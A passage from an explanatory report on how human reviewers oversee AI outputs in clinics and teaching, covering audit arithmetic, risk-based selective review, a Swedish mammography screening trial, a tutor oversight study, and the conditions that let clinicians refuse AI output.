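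Audits of real decisions can fill part of the gap. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a senior radiologist who audits colleagues' decisions on brain scans while a safety officer watches for changes in the AI's performance. The auditor should examine refusals as well as approvals, because approvals alone show how many faults the reviewer misses but not how many the reviewer catches. Suppose a reviewer approves 970 of 1,000 outputs and refuses 30. An auditor examines 200 of the approvals and finds seven faults, which suggests about 34 among the 970. If the auditor then examines the 30 refusals and finds 15 justified, the reviewer caught about 15 of 49 faults (31%) and wrongly stopped 15 of about 951 sound outputs (1.6%).

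### Fewer cases and the power to refuse

None of these trials gave reviewers more time and then counted the errors they caught. The medical records on visit length suggest that spreading extra minutes evenly over all cases would do little. Selective review concentrates the same minutes on the outputs most likely to be wrong.

Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 minutes to check 1,000 drafts, 50 of them faulty. If she spends a minute on each draft, she catches 30% of the faults, or 15. Now suppose she uses a risk score to select 200 drafts, which contain 40 of the faults, and spends five minutes on each. She misses the ten faults in the unread drafts, but she still catches more overall if she finds more than 15 of the 40, or 37.5%. If the extra time doubles the share she catches to 60%, she finds 24. Extra time won't help if she lacks the information to recognize the faults.

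The risk score also has to be high for faulty drafts. If the score comes from the model's own confidence, nobody will read the drafts in which the model is confidently wrong. A clinic can guard against this by also sending the reviewer a small random sample of the drafts scored as low-risk.

In a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, limiting second readings to the mammograms that software scored highest did no visible harm to detection. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, randomly assigned about 80,000 women to that system or the selective one. The selective system needed 44% fewer readings and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the normal system. The radiologists could also see where the software had marked something suspicious,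 so the extra cancers don't show that they read more carefully.

Reviewers can also choose what to read. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, eight tutors reviewed an AI assistant for a university statistics course over three months in 2026. The assistant had 2,493 interactions with students, far too many to check individually as they happened. Each tutor chose which conversations to read and had to comment on at least five a week. By the sixth week, they described the work as boring and tiring.

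The researchers then made six changes, which the tutors used for about three weeks. The most popular were a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing interesting ones with other tutors. Tutors used the filter to find conversations that held their attention. This may well help with inattention, but dull conversations can contain errors too, and conversations chosen for interest can't show how often the assistant goes wrong.

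The study measured how the tutors felt about the work, not how many errors they caught, so nobody knows whether the new interface improved their scrutiny. It does show that reviewers are worn down by not knowing whether their comments have any effect, which was the tutors' main complaint throughout. The assistant changed in response to their comments only once, in week nine. One tutor called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". No change to the interface fixed this, because the tutors could comment on the assistant's answers but couldn't directly correct its behavior.

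Most clinicians can refuse a single output, but refusing may have consequences for them. The evidence that protecting them from those consequences would help is indirect. US military doctors ordered fewer tests for patients who couldn't sue, mock jurors were more lenient toward radiologists once they knew the AI's error rates, and Chinese doctors found it easier to turn patients down when they could point to a rule. In each case, refusal became safer or easier to defend, but nobody measured whether doctors refused the right things.

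A hospital could test this directly by planting errors in the AI outputs its reviewers check. For a random half of the reviewers, it would pass each refusal to a colleague without the reviewer's name and leave refusals out of productivity figures. If these reviewers caught more of the planted errors without rejecting more sound outputs, acquiescence was part of the problem. If both groups missed the same errors, the hospital would do better to spend its money on evidence reviewers can check.

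Reviewers also need a workable alternative when they reject an AI output. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that a patient's right to refuse AI means little unless a clinically reasonable alternative exists, and the same is true of a doctor's authority to reject AI output. A doctor can discard a drafted reply and write her own in a minute. But if the hospital has replaced its night radiologist with software, a doctor who distrusts a scan report at 3 a.m. may have nobody to call for another reading, even if she has full authority to reject it.
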